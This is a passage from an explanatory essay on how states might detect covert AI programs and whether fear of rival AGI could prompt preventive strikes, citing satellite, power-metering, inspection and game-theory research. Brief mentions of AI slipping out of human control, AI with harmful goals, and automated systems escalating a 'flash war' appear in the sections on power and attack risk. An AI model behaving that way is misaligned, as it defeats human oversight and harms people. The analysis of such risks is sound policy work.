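A search for a secret AI program could start with chips, because very few companies can make the best ones. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Data centers also contain other specialized components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using their suppliers' public statements and private records to find hidden sites. Procurement records can reveal even military purchases. The research behind ETO's *The National Security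 Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* covers thousands of AI-related procurement documents that China's military published over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips.

However, purchase records miss a lot of smuggled chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. If the highest figure is right, most of China's AI computing power at the time was smuggled.

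Chips use a great deal of electricity and turn it into heat, which the building has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's researchers find likely sites through news reports, permits and company statements, then check them on satellite images. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

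Analysts can estimate how much power a data center's computers use by counting the fans on its cooling units in satellite images. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, but some errors are larger. In one case, analysts mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A secretive government would not publish permits, so a foreign analyst would depend more on the images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as a valuable independent check on what companies and officials disclose. Construction takes months or years, and even free, low-resolution images can show land being cleared.

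Changes in what researchers do can also reveal a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A foreign government might draw a similar conclusion if a country's best AI researchers left their companies and stopped publishing. The sign would be weaker today, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret.

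Someone inside the program could reveal the most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, whistleblowers and unintentional leaks among the ways to check for secret work. An article on the CIA's website, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical spying cheap while flooding the world with disinformation and noise.

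### How large a program could stay hidden?

The largest known AI data center by power is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computers draw 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI. The largest by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which is equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's public database can draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts for computing alone, more than New York City's peak electricity demand.

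A site the size of Colossus 2 could not stay hidden for long, but a smaller one could escape notice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how a data center's outward signs weaken as it gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | A large industrial site with its own substation |
| 10,000 | 10–13 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside an unusually small building |
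| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling towers are useful evidence because they are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have one, compared with 3% of the rest. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into about 2,000 square meters, so its cooling equipment would be unusual for a building that size.

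Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. They base this figure on one open-source analysis, in which a computer program recognized every data center above 10 MW from satellite images but missed the four smaller ones. They cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than public researchers.

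The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much computing power China could hold back from an agreement to limit AI. A reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the agreement. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any known site holds today. That amount would be at most 1.4% of the world's total only if the total exceeded 100 million H100-equivalents, about five times what it was at the end of 2025. The estimate does not include the chance that someone discovers the project once it is running.

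These figures are hard to compare because one covers a single building and the other covers a whole country's hidden chips, but both suggest that a determined state could conceal a program large enough to matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. At half their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the training limit in about 28 hours, while 16 would take about two years.

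A hidden site would be small compared with the leading companies' data centers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated in 2025 that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends continued. A secret site with 100,000 would have 4% of that. It might reproduce what others had already built, but it would need much better methods to overtake them.

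### Does finding the building reveal its use?

In 2007 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building at al-Kibar in Syria contained a nuclear reactor. They had low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program, because they had not found the other facilities it would need. That doubt was another reason President Bush decided not to bomb the building.

The gap is wider for AI, because thousands of data centers have ordinary uses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. There may be tens of thousands of smaller ones. Other businesses also use a lot of electricity day and night. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, and the largest can draw up to 500 MW.

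Renting computing power makes the user even harder to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent from Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for any particular data center are often secret. A government could rent part of a commercial site, or spread its training over several, without constructing a new building. Training across scattered sites is less efficient, but developers are getting better at it.

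In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a large military complex in Beijing might conceal an AI data center. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and says China would hide such evidence if the program existed. That may be true, but then the lack of evidence cannot count against his suspicion. A government that reasoned this way could suspect almost any large construction site.

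The electricity supply might give better evidence of what the chips are used for. During most large training runs, thousands of chips work in step, and their combined power use rises and falls in a recognizable pattern. Answering users' questions produces a different pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp could separate training from other work with 97% accuracy by clamping a sensor around a chip's power cables. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% with measurements from inside the chip. When the operator disguised the work, their accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases.

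An inspector would rarely get that close to the chips, so the paper also models a power meter for a whole data center. It concludes that such a meter can detect training when the chips work in step, and that hiding the training from it is expensive. But the operator must not control the meter, which may require the suspected state's cooperation. A positive reading would show only that someone was training a model, not whether the model was for medical research, a chatbot or an army.

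### Could an attacker tell how capable the models are?

A foreign government can test a model that a company sells to the public, but not one that only insiders can use. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that China would have to steal Mythos, an Anthropic model then closed to the public, to find out what it could do. A model from a secret state program would presumably have fewer users and be better guarded than Mythos.

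Without access to the model, outsiders tend to judge a program by its hardware, but better algorithms make that unreliable. The European think tank CFG estimates that AI algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s and 130 MW today would need about 11,000 H100s and 14 MW in two years. A year later it would need less than 5 MW, which is too small for satellites to detect reliably. Agreements that limit chips would therefore have to tighten every year to have the same effect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) instead covers limits on the research itself and catalogs 28 ways to check that states comply, some aimed at covert projects.

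The final training run can understate the size of an AI program, as the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. Gregory Allen told Congress that the final run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. About 2,000 chips could do that in two months, in a building that Koopmanschap and Barten would expect satellites to miss. But Allen notes that these figures leave out hundreds of earlier experiments. An analyst who saw only the final run would underestimate the program, and even if they saw all of DeepSeek's chips, they could not tell which experiments had worked.

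Even a spy with full access could not say when a secret AI program had become dangerous enough to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that there is no definite point at which an AI project becomes a threat to another country's existence. A state could also enlarge its training runs gradually enough that no single step alarmed its rivals. He adds that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than using espionage to follow its development. Some critics of MAIM think it would fail because states could not observe each other's programs well enough.

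### Why would inspections be hard to agree on?

A state accused of having a secret program could invite inspectors, as many states do with their nuclear plants. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this may not work for AI. They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

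If civilian and military uses of AI look alike, then to tell them apart inspectors have to study the algorithms, the training data and the way the models are used. If AI is also used in banks, factories and weapons, the same inspection exposes commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI is therefore in a "dead zone" for arms control. Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than most governments could accept, so two states might fail to agree on a limit even if both wanted one.

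Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, but nuclear plants are a separate and fairly small part of an economy. IAEA inspectors can count fuel rods, measure uranium and install cameras without learning much about a country's aircraft or banks. A data center might hold bank records, a company's unreleased products and an army's plans for moving supplies, so its owner has much more to lose by letting a foreign inspector examine what the computers are doing.

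Power meters might weaken this argument a little. A meter that can detect training doesn't need access to any code, so it reveals much less than a full inspection. It could help two governments enforce a ban on all large training runs, but not a ban on only military runs, since its measurements would not distinguish those from civilian ones.

Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the chokepoints of technologies that depend on specialized factories. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that one company makes nearly all the best chips. They would probably reply that Chinese developers have kept up despite American restrictions on chip sales. Their claim is more convincing for models and methods, which states can copy and hide much more easily than hardware.

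They propose that the leading states and companies make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. They compare this to long-range missiles and space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union at first deployed in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos while the space rockets still stood on open launch pads, so each side could tell them apart by satellite. A similar distinction for AI could reduce suspicion between governments that want their intentions to be understood. But a government hiding a military program would have no reason to make it recognizable, and its rivals might fear a general-purpose model even if it had no separate military version.

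### How have governments been wrong before?

**Iraq, 2003.** American intelligence agencies concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. One reason for the nuclear conclusion was that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up.

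UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded within two weeks. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles either and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

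The agencies had made the opposite mistake before the 1991 Gulf War, when they missed most of Iraq's nuclear sites. That failure made analysts reluctant to believe Iraq had nothing left, and they tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. A government that had once been surprised by a rival's AI might overreact in the same way.

**Kumchang-ri, North Korea, 1998–99.** American satellites photographed thousands of workers digging a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, near North Korea's known nuclear center at Yongbyon. US officials suspected it was for a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit, but let an American team in during May 1999 after months of talks and a promise of food aid. The team found miles of empty tunnels whose layout was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, and a second visit a year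 later found nothing new.

The United States had correctly identified a large, secret excavation but not its purpose. Nobody outside North Korea knows for certain what the tunnels were meant to hold. An air strike would have destroyed an empty site and might have started a war. It would probably also have left the Americans believing they had stopped North Korea from building a bomb, because they could not have looked inside.

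**Programs found late.** In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 uranium centrifuges. The visitors were astonished. Satellites had watched Yongbyon for decades, but North Korea had installed the machines in an existing building. Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar around 2001. By 2007, when Israel obtained photographs from inside and became sure of the building's purpose, the reactor was almost finished.

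Satellites helped in all of these cases, but they were poor at showing what was under a roof or a mountain. Pictures from inside settled the question in Syria, and a visit settled it in North Korea. An attacker who wanted similar confidence about an AI program would need comparable inside evidence, such as a reliable source on the staff or a stolen copy of the model.

### How sure should an attacker be after a positive finding?

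Even a good test produces many false alarms if few of the suspect sites belong to a secret AI program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government suspects 1,000 data centers, and 50 of them belong to such a program. A test that flags 90% of those 50 sites and 10% of the 950 innocent ones would flag 45 secret sites and 95 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged sites would be false alarms.

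| | Real sites | Innocent sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged sites, or about 32%, are real. An official who hears that the test is "90% accurate" may assume that a flagged site is 90% likely to be real and order a strike that is about twice as likely to hit an innocent site as a real one. In the earlier test for acting on suspicion, reducing the chance that the program exists from 50% to 32% lowers the acceptable cost of a strike from 2 to about 1.3.

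A second test with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag about 40 of the 45 real sites and 10 of the 95 innocent ones, so a site flagged by both tests would have an 81% chance of being real. But if both tests respond to the same thing, such as heavy power use at a cryptocurrency mine, the second adds nothing. The claims about Iraq's mobile laboratories seemed stronger than they were because they relied so heavily on one informant, Curveball. At al-Shifa, the main physical evidence was a single soil sample.

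Concealment also makes a positive result less reliable. If the rival state hides its sites well enough that the test flags only half of them, analysts will miss 25 of the 50 real sites, and only 25 of the 120 sites they flag (21%) will be real.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few real sites. Recognizing every real site would raise the original 32% chance that a flagged site is real only to 34%, while halving the false alarms, from 10% of innocent sites to 5%, would raise it to 49%. Analysts who want to avoid a mistaken attack should therefore put much of their effort into looking for innocent explanations, which is difficult when leaders are pressing them for proof of a threat.

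## How much power do strategists expect advanced AI to bring?

Even a government that knew its rival had a secret AI program would have to judge how much power the finished AI would bring. In the simple test for acting on suspicion, that judgment sets L, the loss that a successful strike would avoid. Strategists disagree widely. Some expect superintelligence to let its owner disarm a nuclear power, while others expect it to bring better weapons and a richer economy, which nuclear-armed rivals could tolerate.

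### The argument for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments that AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He thought that if AI rapidly improved itself, a lead of a few months could mean having AI far beyond human level while a rival's was still roughly at human level. The resulting military advantage, he wrote, "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents," a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Some strategists add that the leader could make its advantage permanent, because its AI would keep improving faster than anyone else's.

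In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four abilities that advocates say AGI could give a state.

| Claimed ability | How it would affect a rival |
|---|---|
| Offensive military and cyber power | The rival could not protect its forces or the systems that control them |
| Strategic defense | The rival's nuclear missiles would no longer get through, so they would no longer deter |
| Explosive economic growth | The rival could not match the owner's industry or armed forces |
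| Control of information | The owner could manipulate the rival's politics from outside |

Better offense or defense could undermine nuclear deterrence directly. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that officials expect AGI to greatly strengthen surveillance, military research and cyber offense. It also raises the possibility that the first country to get AGI could take an adversary's nuclear arsenal offline.

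Economic growth would shift the balance of power more slowly. AI that helps design better AI and chips could speed up its own development, and then research in general. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of them thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A smaller speedup in economic growth could still change the balance of power. If two countries had equal economies and one grew by 30% a year while the other grew by 3%, the first would be about three times as large after five years and ten times as large after ten.

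CNAS is more cautious, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable. The AI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS names five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. Three resemble items on Mueller's list: growth, military capability and influence over information. The other two are a large-scale loss of control over the AI and the technology's political effects, either of which could weaken the country that built it.

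Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States or China would stay ahead long enough to reshape the international order. They expect the two countries to reach major milestones close together, and they think the leading country would be too unsure how long its advantage would last to take dramatic action.

### Could AGI overcome nuclear deterrence?

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon, who developed the bargaining model of war, argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state. Nuclear weapons made it possible for a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite its wealth and military superiority, has not forced it to give them up. By this reasoning,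 even explosive growth would not enable a country with AGI to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more. A government with AGI might win a minor border dispute, but a rival could still refuse a demand that threatened its own survival.

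A state could escape this situation only if it could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon considers both unlikely.

A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Suppose, hypothetically, that the rival has 100 weapons in separate places and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would have a 63% chance of missing at least one. If it had a 99.9% chance against each weapon, it would still have about a 10% chance of missing at least one.

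AGI might improve those odds, but Fearon argues that the attacker could not know the true odds. The attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. A simulation would have to rely on assumptions, so a leader could not tell whether a forecast of 99.9% was accurate or badly wrong.

The rival would also respond, perhaps by adding decoys, disconnecting its control systems from outside networks and making some choices at random. Even a superintelligence could not predict a coin toss it could not observe. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer. A cyberattack on the rival's command system would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system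 recovered.

Fearon thinks a near-perfect defense would be even harder to build. The rival could add missiles and decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. A country could not test its whole defense against a real nuclear attack, so its leaders would never know how many weapons might get through.

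He makes one large exception for AGI that could control the minds of generals or whole populations, against which he sees no obvious defense. But he regards such control as fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division rather than obedience.

#### What advantages would remain?

Fearon still expects AGI to be useful in war. It could help a state defeat a country that has no nuclear weapons, or seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival doesn't consider vital. If China developed much better targeting before the United States did, for example, it might be able to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in a war over Taiwan. A state whose AI could disrupt a rival's military communications while protecting its own would also have a great advantage, at least for a time.

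He guesses that once several states had AGI, it would help defenders more than attackers, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. Fear of cyberattack could also make leaders less confident that any complicated operation would work. Turning even an excellent weapon design into a working force takes time, because people have to build factories, train units and settle disagreements within their organizations.

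His greatest concern is that AGI could help terrorists and other small groups make biological or chemical weapons. The United States and China would share this danger, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Bombing a rival government's data center would do little to reduce that danger if similar models were available elsewhere.

#### How convincing is his argument?

Fearon objects to discussions that assume superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. If that were true, he argues, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all such AI work at once, including one's own, rather than race to build it first, because no safeguard would make it safe to trust any government with that much power.

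Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to imagine. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

Some of Fearon's limits would apply to any intelligence, however great, because it could not see information that does not exist or test an attack that can happen only once. His confidence in countermeasures is easier to question because they take time to put in place. He acknowledges that the speed of a rival's response would depend on its politics and organizations. If AI improved very quickly, a country might become vulnerable before it had moved its weapons or replaced its control systems. That period of vulnerability would probably be short, but a frightened government would worry about it.

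### Can a mistaken belief cause an attack?

Mueller points out that leaders act on what they expect AGI to do. Even if Fearon is right, a government might therefore attack to stop a rival from getting a weapon that could never have worked.

The possibility that AGI would be decisive can strongly influence even a leader who isn't convinced it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader sees a 90% chance that a rival's AGI would do the country 2 units of harm and a 10% chance that it would do 1,000. The expected loss is about 102 units, nearly all of it from the outcome the leader considers unlikely. If Fearon is right, though, the risk of nuclear retaliation would remain high even from a rival with much less advanced AI.

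Mueller advises a government leading in AI to avoid exaggerating AI's military potential, since this could frighten a rival that is behind. He admits that the United States would find this difficult, because its government has little control over what people say about AGI, and AI companies can attract investment by predicting dramatic changes. Mueller also warns that desperate states sometimes start wars they are likely to lose, as Japan did in 1941. Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively.

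#### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Kreps fears the uncertain period before AGI arrives because a state that cannot tell what its rival is building, or why, tends to assume the worst and respond in ways that alarm the rival. She would prefer AGI to arrive quickly and openly, because governments could then use it to forecast the effects of measures such as sanctions or a blockade, and would be less likely to misread each other.

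Her argument depends on governments being able to see test results, the size of training runs or other signs of progress. A secret program would hide these, so rapid development would leave its rivals just as uncertain and give them less time to investigate. Another difficulty is that her main historical example, the crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, happened after nuclear weapons had arrived.

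Brundage worries more about speed. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence, talk to each other's military officers and agree on ways to reduce the risk of war. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. If a government believed that its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons, it might feel that it had to strike at once, even on incomplete evidence. (Brundage calls this preemptive war, but it would be preventive in the sense used here unless the rival was also about to attack.)

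He also fears a "flash war," in which automated military systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can stop it. Mueller considers accidental wars very unlikely based on the historical evidence, but that evidence comes from wars in which people made the decisions.

Brundage has the stronger case when the program is secret. In the bargaining model, states can manage a gradual shift in power through a series of small concessions, but a sudden shift may leave them with no acceptable deal. Secrecy makes this worse because the rival may learn about the shift only when it is nearly complete.

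### When would a government be most likely to attack?

In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a paper for RAND, Burdette and Demelash identify variables that affect the pressure for preventive attack and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

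According to the newsletter Import AI, the risk of an attack depends heavily on how powerful leaders believe AI will be. The risk is highest if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these changes to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. A leader who expects a rival's advantage to be large but brief has less reason to risk a war over it, because the leader's own country would soon catch up.

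One possible explanation for the finding about monopolies is that a government that already had AGI would know the technology worked, might have better weapons because of it, and could expect to lose its advantage if it waited. A government without AGI, which people usually imagine as the attacker, would have to guess whether its rival was about to succeed, and would face a stronger opponent if it waited too long. Research on nuclear programs similarly suggests that conflict is most likely when a dominant state faces a rising but still weak one. If the same is true of AI, the hidden building in the opening scenario might be in most danger when the watching state had AGI and its rival was secretly catching up.

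In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and other important actors in an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments sometimes used military action when they thought they were falling behind, to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI." The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, so the game is better evidence that people can find this reasoning persuasive than that real leaders would act on it.

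#### Reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, list several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so many leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker might fail to eliminate a rival's program, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

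The tendency to dismiss superintelligence is the least dependable of these protections, because it could disappear as AI improves. The other two would remain, because a convincing demonstration of a rival's AI might frighten leaders but would not make the rival's nuclear weapons less dangerous or its program easier to destroy.

Rendall and colleagues are not confident that these reasons would be enough. They note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and think a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's best AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily during an AI race.

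The Cuban case supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to, because President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade instead of bombing the missile sites, and the crisis ended in a deal that included the quiet removal of American missiles from Turkey. Leaders who are willing to risk war may still try less violent measures first. But a halt to AI training would be much harder to see than Soviet ships turning around at the blockade.

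#### Does the argument for racing also justify an attack?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. People who favor a race often assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. If that is true and the rival knows it, the rival has good reason to attack before the race is over, and a larger advantage makes racing more dangerous.

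*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, similarly lists a decisive advantage as one of four key assumptions behind the case for racing. They argue that racing faces severe problems even if one accepts central parts of its supporters' view. Rendall and colleagues cite the pair's suggestion that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

A supporter of racing could reply that the rival might not go to war, either because it doubts that AGI would bring a decisive advantage or because it expects an attack to fail. But a rival with those doubts may not be racing very hard, which reduces the need to race against it. And if an attack would fail only because the leading country has dispersed and protected its program, those precautions take money and time that the country could have spent on moving faster.

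### What do game models add?

Game theorists can work out how two governments would behave given particular goals and choices. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simple game to ask when a race to AGI has this structure.

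Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and a faster, riskier one, without knowing the other's choice. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and gains A, while the other gains B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss of c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

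A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both will accelerate. Suppose being first is worth 10 (A), being second is worth 2 (B), and a country that stays at the baseline pace while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of being first (x). The gain from accelerating alone is then (0.5 − 0.25) × (10 − 2) = 2. The table gives each country's expected result for a smaller and a larger shared danger.

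| Choices | Shared danger of 1 | Shared danger of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster country, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster country, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the danger is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both end up with 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. When the danger is 3, neither gains by accelerating first, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would get 3 instead of 1. Cooperation is then possible, but it depends on trust. Suspecting that the rival has a secret program could be enough to restart the race, even if the program doesn't exist.

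Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in repeated rounds until one develops AGI. Cooperation becomes easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This threat works only if the countries can detect cheating, which a covert program is designed to prevent.

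The players in this game can choose only how fast to develop AI, so its results don't directly show whether either would attack. The players also have the same information and agree on the size of the danger. Real governments may not, and the one that sees less danger may be the one that accelerates.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. In his first game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, so both sabotage. He then adds powerful new weapons from AGI, repeated encounters and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the competition more unstable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI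 or AI with harmful goals.

Repeated encounters make matters worse in Root's game, but Abraham and colleagues find they can help. The difference probably reflects what the players can do and what they gain while they wait for AGI. This disagreement is a reason not to treat either model as a forecast. Both models' results suggest, however, that two rivals are more likely to hold back if they fear the same disaster. A government that fears only its rival's victory has less reason to slow down and more reason to consider sabotage.

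### Did a Washington think tank call for strikes on China?

On August 27, 2026, CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive, and uses what it calls "informed speculation" to examine the choices each government would face. It divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it.

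CNAS makes nine recommendations to American policymakers in its executive summary. One is a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI program. The recommendation doesn't mention bombing, and intervention could also include sabotage or other measures. Other recommendations are to set up diplomatic channels with China about AI and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. The United States would have little reason to prepare to steal a finished Chinese system if it planned to stop China from building one whatever the consequences.

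News coverage of Jacob Stokes's report focused on a more dramatic part. According to press accounts, Stokes wrote that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centers that trained and ran the system, possibly before China had finished it. He also wrote that American agencies would have to choose targets and weapons and weigh the risks.

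TechRadar's headline about bombing Chinese data centers exaggerated Stokes's argument. He treated strikes as an option in one extreme situation, but he did not recommend attacking China now. An exercise might lead officials to conclude that strikes would be useless or far too dangerous. Chinese officials could still find the discussion alarming, since they cannot know whether the exercise is meant to test an idea or prepare for an attack.

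#### How much does China want AGI?

The CNAS report's account of Chinese policy makes a crash program look less likely than its discussion of strikes might suggest. The report considers four interpretations of the evidence and concludes that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mixture of them. AGI is rising on the government's list of AI priorities, but it is not the main goal of China's AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

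Rendall and colleagues also say China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States focuses more on building the most advanced models. Chinese leaders might choose to follow close behind, as Mueller suggests, if they expected China to put AGI to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control AGI built by a private company.

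If these assessments are right, China has less reason to attack American AI than it would if its leaders expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world. Its own AI program may also be less threatening than Americans fear. But both conclusions depend on beliefs that Chinese leaders could change quickly and without saying so. A company's sudden breakthrough, or evidence that the United States was preparing to use AGI against China, might persuade them that it was too risky to stay behind.

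## Would threats to attack AI projects stop states from building them?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states use threats of sabotage to keep one another from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang co-founded the AI company Scale. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predicted that MAIM would become the norm as governments realized what was at stake.

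### How would MAIM work?

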